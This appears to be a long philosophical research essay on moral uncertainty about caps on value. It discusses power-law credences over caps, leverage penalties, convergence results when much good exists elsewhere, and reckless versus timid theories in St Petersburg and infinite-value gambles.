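The main case for a light tail is that people's reasons for believing in a cap favor a low one. The intuition about common-sense utopia supports a cap of at most a thousand utopias, and it counts against a cap of 10^20 utopias just as it counts against the linear view. Moorhouse and MacAskill say that the caps that match our ethical intuitions are low. They add that views with higher caps behave increasingly like linear ones and fail to respect intuitions about common-sense utopia, which makes them seem "particularly under-motivated".

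The forum post *Uncommon Utilitarianism #3* offers introspective support for a cap. When its author imagines building an ideal utopia, further improvements seem to approach an optimum. If value were unbounded, the author would expect to keep finding changes that improved the world by similar amounts. In the comments, the author puts the bound very high, above what humanity could hope for even if superintelligent AI turned out well, but not wildly higher.

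One commenter on the post argues that a bound low enough to matter in practice looks like insensitivity to scale, while an astronomically high one is indistinguishable in practice from no bound. Another wonders whether people feel they are approaching an optimum merely because they get used to their circumstances. Both comments suggest that someone could feel this way even if the cap were far higher than it seemed.

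Suppose she is 99% confident that the intuition is right and the cap is at most 1,000 utopias. In the remaining 1%, the intuition is wrong and she is again ignorant of the cap's scale, so she spreads her credence evenly over the orders of magnitude from 10^3 to 10^23. Then 10^10 utopias are worth about 67 million on average, of which the low caps contribute at most 990. The intuition greatly reduces her credence in high caps, but it doesn't determine how that credence is spread among them.

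She could object that if the intuition has misled her, she has no reason to believe in a cap at all. On this view, people who trust the intuition should believe in a low cap and everyone else should accept the linear view, which leaves almost no credence for high caps. This is the best argument for a light tail, but someone who is certain that value has a cap can't use it. Anyone else who uses it moves credence from high caps to the linear view, which makes her average unbounded anyway.

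Some reasons for believing in a cap don't depend on where it is. *Uncommon Utilitarianism #3* outlines a proof by the philosopher Vann McGee about agents with unbounded utility functions. Under certain assumptions, a bookmaker can offer such an agent an infinite series of bets that the agent considers favourable individually but that together guarantee a loss. Any bound on utility prevents this, because the stakes have to grow without limit. Someone who believes in a cap for this reason has as much reason to accept a cap of 10^100 as a cap of 10. She may also want her average to be bounded, but wanting this isn't evidence that the cap is low.

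### Penalties for high stakes

Perhaps credence should fall as the stakes rise. In one puzzle, a stranger threatens to harm an astronomical number of people, N, unless given five dollars. If credence in such threats falls more slowly than N rises, a large enough threat will always succeed. The economist Robin Hanson suggested a reason for credence to fall just as fast. In a world with N people, very few can be in a position to decide the fate of all the others. So before considering any other evidence, a person's chance of being one of them is about 1 in N. This reduction is called a leverage penalty.

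If we could penalise high caps by dividing the credence in each cap by its size, the expected cap would always be finite. This is because multiplying each penalised credence by its cap gives back the original credence, and the original credences add up to 1. The penalty adds 1 to the tail exponent, so even a very slowly falling tail ends up with an exponent of at least 1, and the expected cap is finite even when the exponent is exactly 1. Up to a constant factor, the resulting average is the same as on the common-range scale.

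However, Hanson's reasoning depends on counting people, and that doesn't carry over to caps. A moral theory with a cap of 10^6 units and one with a cap of 10^20 are both compatible with the same population, the same physical facts, and the same person in the same position. If the higher cap is correct, it is correct for everyone, so believing in it doesn't require her to think that she is special. The penalty may apply to the factual claim that one of her choices could create 10^20 units of good, but that lowers the probability of getting a large amount of good, not her credence that it would be valuable.

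A simpler example shows why moral claims shouldn't receive this penalty. Suppose someone is unsure whether insect suffering matters, and then learns that there are a thousand times as many insects as she thought. If insect suffering matters, a thousand times as much is now at stake, but she has no reason to think it a thousandth as likely to matter.

She could penalise large numbers directly, without appealing to anyone's position. A commenter on *Uncommon Utilitarianism #3* points out that unbounded utility causes few problems if probabilities shrink quickly enough as the stakes grow. For example, if each planet is worth 1 and the probability of exactly n planets is 2^(−n), the expected value of the universe is only 2. The author replies that this requires a very strange prior that penalises big things and large numbers.

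Such a penalty is less harmful for facts than for values. Someone who began with a strong prior against a large universe could still change her mind after looking through a telescope. But if she gave a cap of 10^20 a credence of 1 in 10^20, no comparable evidence could change her mind, even if the cap really were that high.

### Whether evidence could settle the exponent

Intuitions about gambles are the most obvious evidence about caps, but each one gives only limited information. If we measure good in utopias, refusing to trade one guaranteed utopia for a chance p of a prize, however large the prize, suggests that the cap is at most 1/p. Distinguishing a cap of 10^10 from a cap of 10^20 therefore requires reliable judgements about chances smaller than 1 in 10^10, which few people would claim to have. The tail exponent depends on still higher caps, so estimating it this way requires judgements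 about even smaller chances.

If we instead treat the refusal as her considered preference, after accounting for all her moral uncertainty, it constrains her credence much more. If she would refuse a 0.1% chance of any prize, however large, and she maximises expected choiceworthiness, then V can never exceed 1,000 times the value of one utopia. Assuming that no cap is below one utopia, her expected cap is at most 1,000. Her credence that the cap is above 10^6 can then be at most 0.1%, and her credence that it is above 10^20 at most 1 in 10^17. If she isn't that confident, she can't keep both the preference and the averaging rule. Forethought presents the judgement as a common-sense intuition, which one can treat as serious evidence but not as final.

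Preferences about particular amounts of good can't show whether her average has a ceiling. With α = 1.1, V is 10.37 at a trillion units and never exceeds 11. If she moves one billionth of her credence to a tail with α = 0.5, V at a trillion units rises by about 0.002, but V no longer has a ceiling. No one could report preferences precisely enough to tell these cases apart. Even perfectly precise answers would determine S only up to the largest amount she was asked about.

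Whether an intuition changes the exponent depends on how likely she would be to have it if the cap were higher. Suppose people who can't grasp large numbers would feel that value levels off around one utopia whether the true cap was 10^10 or 10^20. Then having that feeling lowers her credence in both caps by the same factor and leaves the exponent unchanged.

The exponent changes only if the evidence becomes steadily less likely as the cap rises. This happens in Weitzman's model, where a larger spread makes an observation less likely to fall near the centre, so each observation adds 1 to the exponent. Intuitions could work similarly if people sensed value levelling off at a point equally likely to be anywhere between zero and the true cap. A cap a million times higher would then make them a million times less likely to sense the levelling off around one utopia. A single intuition of this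 kind would add 1 to the exponent and make the expected cap finite.

But she can't be sure that intuitions track the cap in this way. If there is even a 1% chance that people would sense value levelling off around one utopia wherever the cap was, the intuition can reduce her credence in very high caps, relative to a cap of one utopia, by at most a factor of about a hundred. Beyond caps of about a hundred utopias, the tail of her credence distribution gradually returns to its original rate of decline.

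## What the average implies for the resources within reach

The resources within humanity's reach are finite, so only the part of V up to the largest reachable amount, M, affects what anyone can achieve. Under a theory with an abrupt cap above M, every reachable unit counts in full, as it does on the linear view. A smooth cap has to be several times higher than M to have nearly the same effect. On the tanh curve, half of the reachable resources achieve 61% of the value of all of them if the cap equals M, 51% if it is three times M, and 50.1% if it is ten times M.

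How a person divides her credence among abrupt caps above M therefore does not affect how she values reachable amounts. Suppose M is 10^22 units and her credence has a power-law tail with α = 1. Her expected cap is infinite, but only because of the 1 in 10^22 credence she gives to caps above M. If she moved all of that credence to a single cap at M, her average could not exceed about 51.7, but she would still make the same choice between any two reachable outcomes or gambles over them.

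### From one star system to 10^22

Forethought estimates that humanity could reach roughly 10^22 star systems. Divided among the 20 billion galaxies that Moorhouse and MacAskill count, that is an average of about 500 billion systems per galaxy. The Milky Way may have several times fewer, but this would make little difference to the comparisons below.

Let a common-sense utopia confined to one star system be 1 unit of good, and suppose that every other system could hold as much. Suppose also that the lowest possible cap is 1 unit, that the cap applies to the difference humanity makes, and that no future contains any bads. The first three rows of the table use the power-law formulas. The fourth gives equal credence to a cap at each order of magnitude from 1 to 10^44 units.

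| Credence about the cap | Utopia's share of the maximum value | Share achieved with half the resources | Resources needed for half the maximum value |
|---|---|---|---|
| α = 2 | 50% | about 100% | 1 system |
| α = 1 | 1.9% | 98.7% | 6 × 10^10 systems |
| α = 0.5 | 5 in 10^12 | 70.7% | a quarter |
| Even spread, 1 to 10^44 | 2 in 10^22 | 50.7% | just under half |
| Linear view | 1 in 10^22 | 50% | half |

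Consider a choice between a certain utopia and a gamble that leads to either the maximum or extinction. The first column of figures also gives the lowest chance of the maximum at which the gamble is worth taking. With α = 1, for example, a utopia has 1.9% of the maximum value, so a 1.9% chance of the maximum is equally good. Someone with α = 2 would want at least an even chance. Someone with the even spread would accept a chance of 2 in 10^22, nearly as low a chance as someone who holds the linear view would accept.

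Moorhouse and MacAskill call a future "mostly-great" if it has at least half the value of the best feasible future. A moral view is "easygoing" if many futures come close to the best on that view, and "fussy" if few do. They set aside unbounded views that flatten out, partly because such views seem fussier than bounded ones. Averages over caps don't have to follow this pattern. On the average for α = 1, which is unbounded, about an eighth of one galaxy is enough to achieve half the value within reach, whereas on the bounded average for the even spread it takes 49% of all accessible systems.

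These two people differ in how much credence they give to caps above M. At 10^22 units, those caps contribute 98% of the value for the even spread, half for α = 0.5, and 2% for α = 1.

The table assumes that a common-sense utopia is the best use of a star system. If efficiency has the fat tail that Moorhouse and MacAskill expect, and the best use of a system produces a thousand times as much good as the utopia, the maximum becomes 10^25 units. The utopia's share stays at 50% for α = 2 and falls only from 1.9% to 1.7% for α = 1. For α = 0.5 it falls to about a thirtieth of what it was, and on the linear view to a thousandth. So if a person's distribution over caps has a light tail, she can be badly wrong about how much good the universe could hold without much effect on her choices.

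### How far one galaxy goes

With α = 1, one galaxy used as well as the utopia uses its resources achieves 54% of the maximum value, and the other 20 billion galaxies add the remaining 46%. An average can be even flatter and still be unbounded. If someone spreads her credence evenly over tail exponents between 1 and 3, one galaxy gives her about 91% of the value within reach, so she would take a guaranteed galaxy over a 90% chance of the whole accessible universe. With α = 0.5, by contrast, one galaxy achieves less than a thousandth of 1% of the maximum.

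This makes the intuition about common-sense utopia easier to keep. To honour it for every conceivable future, a person's average must have a ceiling of at most 1,000 utopias. But she might be confident in refusing the 0.1% gamble only for futures that humanity could reach, in which case her average only has to stay below 1,000 up to M. With α = 1, her average is 51.7 at M and wouldn't reach 1,000 until the amount of good was about 10^434 units. Any tail exponent above about 0.91 would keep it below 1,000 up to M. She can therefore honour the intuition about every feasible future and still have an infinite expected cap.

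Someone who would be easily satisfied by a galaxy might not be satisfied by a utopia. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare two options. The safety-focused option has a 90% chance of common-sense utopia, a 5% chance of a near-best future and a 5% chance of extinction. The upside-focused option has a 70% chance of a near-best future, a 20% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of dystopia. If we replace the dystopia with extinction, to keep bads out of the comparison, and treat the near-best future as the maximum, the upside-focused option is better in every row of the table. Even with α = 2, its expected value is 70% of the maximum, compared with 50% for the safety-focused option. The safety-focused option is better only if the utopia has more than 72% of the maximum value, which requires a tail exponent above about 3.6.

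The shape of the average also affects how to weigh the size of the future against the chance that it happens. Forethought imagines that advanced bioweapons create a 1% risk of human extinction. A strong world government would remove the risk but make future civilisation 5% less valuable at all later times. Forethought concludes that forming the government would be worse than accepting the risk.

Suppose instead that the government reduces the good by 5%, which may reduce the value by more or less than 5%. With α = 1 and all 10^22 systems in use, the value falls by only 0.1%, so removing a 1% risk of extinction is well worth it. With α = 0.5 the value falls by 2.5%, and with the even spread it falls by 4.9%, so Forethought's verdict stands. The verdict changes at a tail exponent α of about 0.8. This doesn't depend on whether the average is bounded, since it is unbounded for both α = 1 and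 α = 0.5.

### When a great deal of good already exists

If the cap applies to the whole universe, the count of good doesn't start from zero. Suppose b units exist elsewhere. Then x further units raise the average from V(b) to V(b + x), so they add the area under S between b and b + x:

V(b + x) − V(b) = ∫ S(t) dt, with t running from b to b + x.

Because S never rises, this amount is at most x × S(b) and at least x × S(b + x). If S barely changes over the interval, the two bounds are almost equal, and the value added is almost exactly proportional to x. With a power-law tail, S(b + x) is (1 + x/b)^(−α) times S(b), so S barely changes whenever b is much larger than x.

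There may well be that much good elsewhere. Tarsney and Thomas report that the observable universe contains about 400 billion galaxies, twenty times as many as humanity could reach. Astronomers have detected no positive curvature in it, which implies that the whole universe is at least 7.7 times as large as the observable part, and so at least 154 times as large as the part humanity could reach. If civilisations arise throughout the universe, at least 99% of them should be out of reach.

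Suppose the inaccessible part is 153 times the size of the accessible part, and its inhabitants fill it with good as densely as humanity could fill the accessible part. Then b is about 1.5 × 10^24 units. With α = 1, S falls by only 0.65% as humanity's contribution grows from nothing to 10^22 units. Half the resources now achieve 50.1% of the value that humanity can add, instead of 98.7%, and a single utopia achieves about 1 part in 10^22, instead of 1.9%. Even with α = 2, half the resources achieve 50.2%. The table's row for the most easygoing person is now almost identical to its row for the linear view.

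If the cap is certainly 1,000 utopias and the universe already holds more than that, nothing humanity does adds any value, and every option is equally good. But if someone is 99.99% confident in that cap and spreads the rest of her credence over far higher ones, the theory she finds most plausible gives her no guidance, and the remaining 0.01% determines every choice about how much good to create. Her intuition that the cap is low then has no influence on what she should do, however confident she is in it, short of certainty.

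The new value curve is nearly straight but very shallow. With α = 1, all 10^22 systems together add only 0.0065 units of value, compared with 51.7 in an otherwise empty universe. This reduction doesn't affect choices between different ways of using the resources, because it applies to all of them. But it makes the resources matter much less relative to anything outside the capped good, such as keeping a promise. For the even spread, the average value of a star system falls only from 0.51 to 0.45, because most of the caps that were above M are also above b.

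Life on Earth so far doesn't provide a large enough b. Tarsney and Thomas estimate conservatively that 6.6 × 10^17 mammals have lived since the extinction of the dinosaurs. If each counts in proportion to its lifespan and cortical neuron count, they are equivalent to about 10^13 present-day humans. A common-sense utopia of century-long lives that lasted a billion years would contain 10^18 people. So even if those mammals had lived as well as the people in the utopia, they would add only a hundred-thousandth of a unit. But Tarsney and Thomas think the average welfare of small wild animals is probably close to zero and may be negative. The case for a large b therefore depends on distant civilisations, a hypothesis they call entirely speculative.

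### How a theory levels off

In arguing that universe-wide caps are linear in practice, Moorhouse and MacAskill assume that humanity's contribution is small enough for the value curve to be nearly straight. Whether it is small enough depends on the curve. On the tanh curve with a cap of one utopia, once the universe holds several utopias, each further one divides the slope by about 7.4, however much good already exists. The first utopia that humanity adds therefore brings about 86% of the value still to be gained, and half the resources within reach achieve nearly all of it.

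The same is true of an average over caps if credence in high caps falls exponentially. With a power-law tail, a larger b makes the curve straighter. Uncertainty about the cap's order of magnitude therefore supports Moorhouse and MacAskill's argument more firmly than certainty about a single low cap does.

Tarsney and Thomas prove results for other kinds of theory. One is average utilitarianism, on which the value of a world is the average welfare of everyone in it. Others multiply average welfare by a function of population size that levels off. If there is a large enough population that nobody's choices affect, these theories come to agree with critical-level utilitarianism, on which each additional person adds the amount by which their welfare exceeds a fixed level. Here that level is the average welfare of the unaffected population.

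In their illustration, ten billion people are alive now with an average welfare of 1, and 10^17 future people with an average welfare of 2 will exist only if humanity avoids a catastrophe that has a 50% chance of happening. The unaffected population has an average welfare of zero. For an average utilitarian, reducing the risk by one in a billion is worth the following sacrifice in the average welfare of people alive now:

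| Size of the unaffected population | Sacrifice worth making |
|---|---|
| None | 2 billionths |
| 10^13 | 4 millionths |
| 10^20 | 2% |

Critical-level utilitarianism also gives 2%, whatever the size of the unaffected population.

These theorems resemble the calculation for caps, but they don't imply it. On an average view, adding happy people makes things worse if they are less happy than the average of everyone else, whereas on the capped theories considered here, more good never makes things worse. The reason for convergence also differs. A large population makes an average respond almost linearly to each newcomer, while a large b matters on the averaged view because it reaches the low caps and leaves the high ones.

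One of their exceptions has a close counterpart among caps. Geometric rank-discounted utilitarianism ranks people from worst off to best off and gives each person's welfare a constant fraction of the weight given to the previous person's. Tarsney and Thomas show that this theory doesn't converge with any additive theory that always counts an increase in someone's welfare as an improvement. Adding people below two others never brings the ratio of those two people's weights closer to one, just as adding good elsewhere never straightens the tanh curve.

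### Doubt about what exists elsewhere

Nobody knows how much good the rest of the universe contains, and Tarsney and Thomas leave uncertainty about it to future research. For some people who are unsure about caps, even a slight doubt about that amount matters a great deal. Suppose a person with α = 1 is almost sure that b is 1.5 × 10^24, but thinks there is a one-in-a-million chance that the universe is otherwise empty. A utopia is worth 1 unit in the empty universe and about 6.5 × 10^−25 units in the crowded one. The empty universe therefore contributes almost all of the utopia's expected value, despite its low probability.

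The utopia's share of the maximum expected value rises from 1 in 10^22 to about 0.015%. If she gives the empty universe a 50% chance, the share returns to 1.9%, the same as if she had never considered distant civilisations. For the even spread, these doubts make little difference, because a star system is worth about half a unit in either universe.

*Average Utilitarianism Implies Solipsistic Egoism* finds a similar effect in average utilitarianism and several related theories. When a person maximises expected value on these theories, her choices can depend overwhelmingly on the tiny probability that she is the only being with welfare. In both cases, the value of a benefit depends so strongly on what else exists that an improbable, nearly empty world can dominate the calculation.

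She could avoid this dependence by counting only good that lies in her causal future, the part of the universe she could affect. Tarsney and Thomas consider this restriction for the theories they study and object that it gives people a reason to improve their own part of the universe even when that makes the whole universe worse. It can also put people at different times in conflict even when they accept the same theory and have the same information.

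A cap can easily produce that conflict. Suppose the cap is known to be 10 units and each generation counts only the good that is still to come when it chooses. The first generation is about to enjoy 10 units, so it sees no value in leaving resources for the second. When the second generation chooses, those 10 units are in the past, so it starts counting from zero and would give full value to the first 10 units those resources could produce.

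## Gambles and infinite outcomes under the averaged view

The resources within humanity's reach limit how large a prize anyone can be offered. Without that limit, a large enough prize could make up for any improbability unless the average has a ceiling.

### The devil's tickets

Beckstead and Thomas imagine a woman on her deathbed who holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives 10 years with probability 0.999. He then offers 100 years with probability 0.999^2, and so on. Each trade multiplies the payoff by ten and cuts its probability by only 0.1%, so each seems well worth making. After 50,000 trades, her ticket gives 10^50,000 years with a probability of less than one in 10^21, and she dies that night.

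A theory can respond to these offers in three ways. A timid theory refuses one of them. However small a drop in probability must be to count as slight, there is some payoff x and some slight drop such that no finite payoff at the lower probability is better than x at the higher one. A reckless theory holds that for any sure payoff and any positive probability, however tiny, some finite payoff at that probability is better. A non-transitive theory ranks some option A above B and B above C, but not A above C.

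Every theory must be timid, reckless or non-transitive. If a theory isn't timid, we can start from any sure payoff and keep finding tickets, each better than the last but with a slightly lower probability of paying out, until that probability is as small as we like. If the theory is also transitive, the last ticket is better than the original sure payoff, so the theory is reckless.

Someone who ranks gambles by expected value is reckless if and only if they treat value as unbounded. If value is unbounded, then for any sure payoff and any positive probability p, some other payoff is more than 1/p times as valuable, so a chance p of it is better. Conversely, if no payoff is more than n times as valuable as the sure one, a chance of less than 1/n is never worth taking instead.

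A person can be reckless even though every theory she takes seriously is timid. Each capped theory is timid because its value function is bounded. But if her expected cap is infinite, her average has no upper bound, and ranking gambles by it makes her reckless. The table shows how large a prize must be for a one-in-a-million chance of it to be as good as 1 unit for certain.

| Credence about the cap | Prize needed |
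|---|---|
| Caps of 1.5^n | No prize is large enough |
| Caps of 2^n | 5 × 10^301,029 units |
| Caps of 4^n | 1.2 × 10^11 units |
| Linear view | 10^6 units |

The person with caps of 2^n is reckless by definition, but she is very hard to tempt. If prizes can't exceed 10^22 units, she won't give up a sure unit for any gamble with less than about a 1 in 74 chance of winning.

She would even refuse most of the devil's trades. Suppose a unit is a year of happy life. Each tenfold increase in the payoff adds about 3.3 to its averaged value, while each trade loses her 0.1% of that value. Once the averaged value passes about 3,300, she loses more than she gains by trading, so she stops after roughly a thousand trades, with a 37% chance of 10^1,000 years. The devil could tempt her further by squaring the payoff instead of multiplying it by ten. That would roughly double its averaged value each time,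 and she would keep trading until she had almost no chance of getting anything.

Someone with a power-law tail and α = 2 is timid. She makes the first three trades and then holds a ticket for 1,000 years. That payoff is worth 1.999, and no payoff is worth more than 2, so no number of extra years would make up for losing another 0.1% of her chance.

### One reckless theory or infinitely many timid ones

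Beckstead and Thomas have their own argument that moral uncertainty makes people reckless. Under the conditions of Harsanyi's theorem, a person's utility function is a weighted sum of the moral theories' utility functions, with positive weights. If any of those theories is reckless, its utility function is unbounded, so the sum is also unbounded and the person is reckless.

Beckstead and Thomas's argument starts from a theory that is already reckless and adds up a finite number of theories. A finite sum of bounded functions is always bounded, so a person with a finite list of timid theories would stay timid. Timid theories alone can produce recklessness only if there are infinitely many of them, a case Beckstead and Thomas do not discuss.

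A single reckless theory makes the sum unbounded however small its weight, so Beckstead and Thomas don't need to say how the theories' values compare. With infinitely many timid theories, whether the sum is unbounded depends on how quickly the weights fall as the caps rise. The person with caps of 2^n is reckless on the common-unit scale but timid on the common-range scale.

Beckstead and Thomas think it is hard to deny that we should give some credence to reckless theories. They note that one could treat their conclusion as an objection to applying expected utility theory to moral uncertainty at all. Someone who gives reckless theories no credence in the hope of escaping their argument still has to consider how her credence is spread over the remaining timid theories, and on what scale she compares them.

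The condition that she follows the theories whenever they all agree is most plausible when uncertainty about the facts is independent of uncertainty about values, as a footnote in their paper explains. This kind of independence also makes it much easier to calculate what a gamble is worth.

### Gambles over amounts of good

Suppose a gamble produces an uncertain amount of good, X, and the cap, C, is also uncertain. On the correct theory, whichever it is, the gamble's outcome is worth min(X, C). This is more than t exactly when both X and C are more than t. If X and C are independent, the probability of that is P(X > t) × S(t), so the gamble's average value is

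∫ P(X > t) × S(t) dt, with t running from 0 to infinity.

Suppose the amount of good and the cap both have power-law tails above 1 unit, so that P(X > t) = t^(−a) and S(t) = t^(−α). Their product is t^(−(a + α)), and the average is finite if and only if a + α is more than 1, in which case it is 1 + 1/(a + α − 1). If both exponents are 0.6, the expected amount of good and the expected cap are both infinite, but the gamble is worth only 6 units. An outcome is worth a lot only if the amount and the cap are both very high, which is much less likely than either alone.

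Whether a gamble has infinite value therefore depends on α and on how slowly the gamble's tail falls. A person with α = 0.6 gives infinite value to gambles with a tail exponent of 0.4 or less. If α is 1, every gamble with a power-law tail has a finite value, and only gambles whose tails fall more slowly than any power can have an infinite one. If α is more than 1, no gamble has an infinite value, because the average has a ceiling.

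The St Petersburg gamble gives a 1/2^n chance of a prize of 2^n units of good, for each positive whole number n. Its expected value on the linear view is infinite. On the averaged view with caps of 2^n, a prize of 2^n units is worth n + 1, so the gamble is worth the sum of (n + 1)/2^n, which is 3. Four units for certain are also worth 3, so someone who holds this view should give up at most 4 units to play.

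A gamble whose prizes grow faster can still have infinite value. To construct one, we choose prizes whose averaged values are 2, 4, 8 and so on. With caps of 2^n, the prizes must contain 2, 8, 128 and 32,768 units of good, with 2^(2^n − 1) units in the nth prize. Each prize then adds 1 to the expected value, so the total is infinite. The same method works for any unbounded value function. Beckstead and Thomas trace this observation back at least to the mathematician Karl Menger in 1934.

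| Prizes, with chances of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, ... | Caps of 1.5^n | Caps of 2^n | Caps of 4^n |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 4, 8, 16, ... | 2.10 | 3 | 5 |
| 4, 16, 64, 256, ... | 2.53 | 5 | Infinite |
| 2, 8, 128, 32,768, ... | 2.25 | Infinite | Infinite |

The figures in the table all assume that the amount of good is independent of the cap, which might not hold. Suppose a future civilisation works out where the cap lies and then creates exactly that much good. With caps of 2^n, it has a 1/2 chance of creating 2 units, a 1/4 chance of creating 4, and so on, just as in the St Petersburg gamble. But because the amount always equals the cap, every unit counts, and the average value is the expected cap, which is infinite. If the amount were independent of the cap, the average value would be 3.

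### A gamble better than all its prizes

A gamble with infinite average value is better than every one of its possible outcomes, because each possible prize is finite and has a finite average value. Beckstead and Thomas point out that this violates the appealing principle that if one gamble is better than every possible outcome of another, it is better than the other gamble. Applied to a St Petersburg gamble and itself, the principle implies that the gamble is better than itself, which is impossible.

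None of the capped theories has this problem. On the theory with a cap of 8 units, the faster-growing gamble for caps of 2^n is worth 5, because it gives a 1/2 chance of 2 units and otherwise reaches the cap. A prize of 8 units is worth 8 on this theory, which is more than the gamble. On the theory with a cap of 2 units, the gamble and all its prizes are equally good. Every other theory on the ladder ranks some of the prizes above the gamble, but these theories disagree about which ones, and after averaging no prize is as good as the gamble.

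Beckstead and Thomas show that recklessness leads to the same problem without any assumption about expected value. If a theory is reckless, then for any payoff there is a second so good that a 1/2 chance of it is better than getting the first for certain, a third so good that a 1/4 chance of it is better than getting the second for certain, and so on. A gamble with a 1/2 chance of the second payoff, a 1/4 chance of the third, and so on is better than each of its outcomes. The argument requires only transitivity and the principle that one gamble is at least as good as another if its outcome is at least as good no matter what happens.

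### Infinite amounts of good

A theory with a cap of c gives an infinite amount of good the value c, so the average value of infinite good across theories is the expected cap. In the three-cap example, the expected cap is 235, so a 1% chance of infinite good is worth 2.35 and doesn't distort the person's choices. With caps of 2^n, the expected cap is infinite, so even a one-in-a-billion chance of infinite good has infinite value and beats a guarantee of any finite amount of good.

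Beckstead and Thomas call this "infinity obsession" and show that reckless theories can hardly avoid it. If a tiny chance of some huge finite payoff is better than a sure thing, the same chance of an infinite payoff is surely better than the sure thing too.

Suppose someone whose theories cap value at 2^n can choose between two gambles. The first gives a 50% chance of infinite good and otherwise nothing. The second gives a 49% chance of infinite good and otherwise 100 units. Both have infinite average value, so comparing their averages doesn't help. She could instead work out how much better the first is on each theory and average those differences. On a theory with a cap of c, the difference is 0.01c − 0.51 × min(100, c), which is positive only if c is more than 5,100. Theories with about 99.98% of her credence therefore favour the second gamble. But the high caps make the average difference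 infinite, so she should choose the first.

In one of Beckstead and Thomas's examples, our distant descendants have reached the limits of technology and are almost certain that infinite value is impossible. They can use their resources to build a utopia or to keep looking for a way to achieve infinite value. If they were infinity-obsessed, they would probably spend nearly everything on the search, and continue for as long as they had the slightest doubt that infinite value was impossible. Their behaviour would be even odder if their obsession came from averaging over caps. They would be certain that some finite amount of good was just as valuable as an infinite amount, and would be searching for the infinite amount only because they didn't know how large that finite amount was.

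The practical effects might be smaller today. Beckstead and Thomas note that a flourishing civilisation is probably in the best position to achieve infinite value, if anyone can, so the same policies may be best whether or not we aim for it. But the reasons for them would change. For example, the main reason to avoid smoking might be to live long enough for someone to discover how to give you infinite value.

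If the cap applies to the whole universe and the universe already contains infinite good, then every finite cap has already been reached, and nothing anyone adds has value on any of the theories. Someone who is unsure whether the universe is like this can ignore the possibility when deciding how much good to create, because it favours no option over any other.

### When goods and bads both have heavy tails

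A gamble that includes bad outcomes may have no average value. Suppose each theory also limits how bad things can get, and the person's credences about this limit follow the same 2^n ladder, independently of the cap on good. Consider a gamble with equal chances of infinite good and infinite bad. On each theory, its value is half the cap on good minus half the size of the limit on bad, which is finite. But averaging over the theories gives infinity minus infinity, which is undefined.

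We can try to calculate it by including only limits up to a certain size and then raising that size. The answer is zero if we always include good and bad limits up to the same size, but it approaches 5 if we always include good limits up to 1,024 times the size of the largest bad limit. We can get any number we like by adding up the same theories in other ways, and her credences give us no reason to prefer one way over another.

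Beckstead and Thomas find it more plausible that there is no limit on how much bads can count, noting that further years of a bad life don't seem to become less bad. If some theories have no such limit, an infinite amount of bad has infinite negative value on those theories, and the average is again undefined.

Finite amounts of good and bad can cause a similar problem. With caps of 2^n on both sides, a gamble might give a 1/2 chance of 4 units of good, a 1/4 chance of 256 units of bad, a 1/8 chance of 2^26 units of good, a 1/16 chance of 2^80 units of bad, and so on. The averaged values of these outcomes are 3, −9, 27 and −81, so they contribute 1.5, −2.25, 3.375 and about −5.06 to the expected value.

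If we pair the first outcome with the second, the third with the fourth and so on, the total for each pair is negative, so the gamble looks like a mixture of smaller gambles that are all worse than nothing. But if we set the first outcome aside and pair the second with the third, the fourth with the fifth and so on, each total is positive, so the gamble looks like a mixture of smaller gambles that are all better than nothing. It can't be both, so we have to deny either that a mixture of good gambles is always good or that a mixture of bad gambles is always bad. Using infinite numbers to represent the preferences doesn't help, because the preferences themselves contradict each other.

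Again, no single capped theory has this difficulty. If both limits are 8 units, the gamble is worth 2/3 of a unit, however we group its outcomes.

### Axioms that require bounded value

Some decision theorists take puzzles like these to show that rational people have bounded utilities. The best-known argument uses the statistician Leonard Savage's axioms for rational preference. In his system, an option assigns an outcome to each possible state of the world, and a person has preferences over all such options. If her utilities were unbounded, she could construct a St Petersburg gamble by assigning ever better outcomes to ever less probable states. The forum post *Utility need not be bounded* explains that such gambles contradict the axioms, so every utility function that satisfies them is bounded.

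The principle at stake is what Russell and Isaacs (2020), in *Infinite Prospects*, call the Countable Sure Thing Principle. It extends Savage's sure-thing principle from a finite number of possibilities to infinite lists of them. Savage's principle says that if one option is at least as good as another whichever possibility is true, it is at least as good overall. If it is also better given one of the possibilities, it is better overall.

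They use the example of Lin to show what goes wrong without it. Lin values money linearly and owns a St Petersburg ticket with prizes in dollars. Someone across town offers to swap her ticket for a similar one based on a different coin, plus $100. She pays $50 for the return trip. When she arrives, she learns that the other ticket has paid $16. Her own ticket is still worth more to her than any finite sum, so she keeps it and goes home $50 poorer. She would have done the same whatever the other ticket had paid, so she would have been better off staying at home. She would also have paid to avoid the news, and she would have rejected the advice of a friend with the same values who had heard it first.

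In one version of this story, the only uncertainty is moral. Suppose a person is sure to bring about either infinite happiness or infinite beauty. Each has its own cap, the caps are independent, and her credences about both follow the 2^n ladder on a common unit. At first, she has no reason to prefer either. Then she learns that the cap on happiness is 16 units. Infinite happiness is now worth 16, while infinite beauty still has infinite expected value, so she would give up a great deal to switch to beauty. She would want to switch whatever the cap on happiness turned out to be. If she had learned the cap on beauty instead, she would have wanted happiness.

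Each capped theory satisfies the Countable Sure Thing Principle because its values are bounded. But the principle applies to the preferences a person acts on, and if she maximises expected choiceworthiness, the average determines those preferences. The average must therefore satisfy the principle too. For the capped theories considered here, it does so only if the expected cap is finite on the scale she uses to compare them.

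Russell and Isaacs show that, for someone with complete and transitive preferences, a version of the principle is equivalent to the ordinary independence axiom together with a condition they call Limitedness. Limitedness rules out any infinite sequence of gambles in which each is at least twice as good as the one before, relative to some baseline. This isn't quite the same as requiring bounded utilities, because it allows one thing to be infinitely better than another. For example, someone might always prefer a higher chance of visiting the aquarium, and use her chance of visiting the park only to break ties. But an unbounded average violates Limitedness, because we can pick amounts of good with averaged values of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on.

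Some people average over theories because they accept expected utility theory, and the result is awkward for them. Russell and Isaacs argue that some of the strongest arguments for Savage's finite principle support the infinite version almost as well. If so, the reasons for averaging might also be reasons against letting the average grow without limit. But those reasons don't settle whether to change the credences, the scale or the way of combining the theories.

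### Defending unbounded value

Defenders of unbounded value can reject Savage's axioms. *Utility need not be bounded* argues that if these axioms imply a bound, they may be flawed. It describes a revised set that keeps every utility function Savage's axioms allow and also permits unbounded ones. The revised axioms admit the St Petersburg gamble as a kind of second-class option, much as mathematicians accept that some functions have infinite integrals. They exclude a version in which the prizes alternate between positive and negative. In another well-known system, Richard Jeffrey and Ethan Bolker's, every option has a finite utility, but utilities can be unbounded because people can't construct gambles at will.

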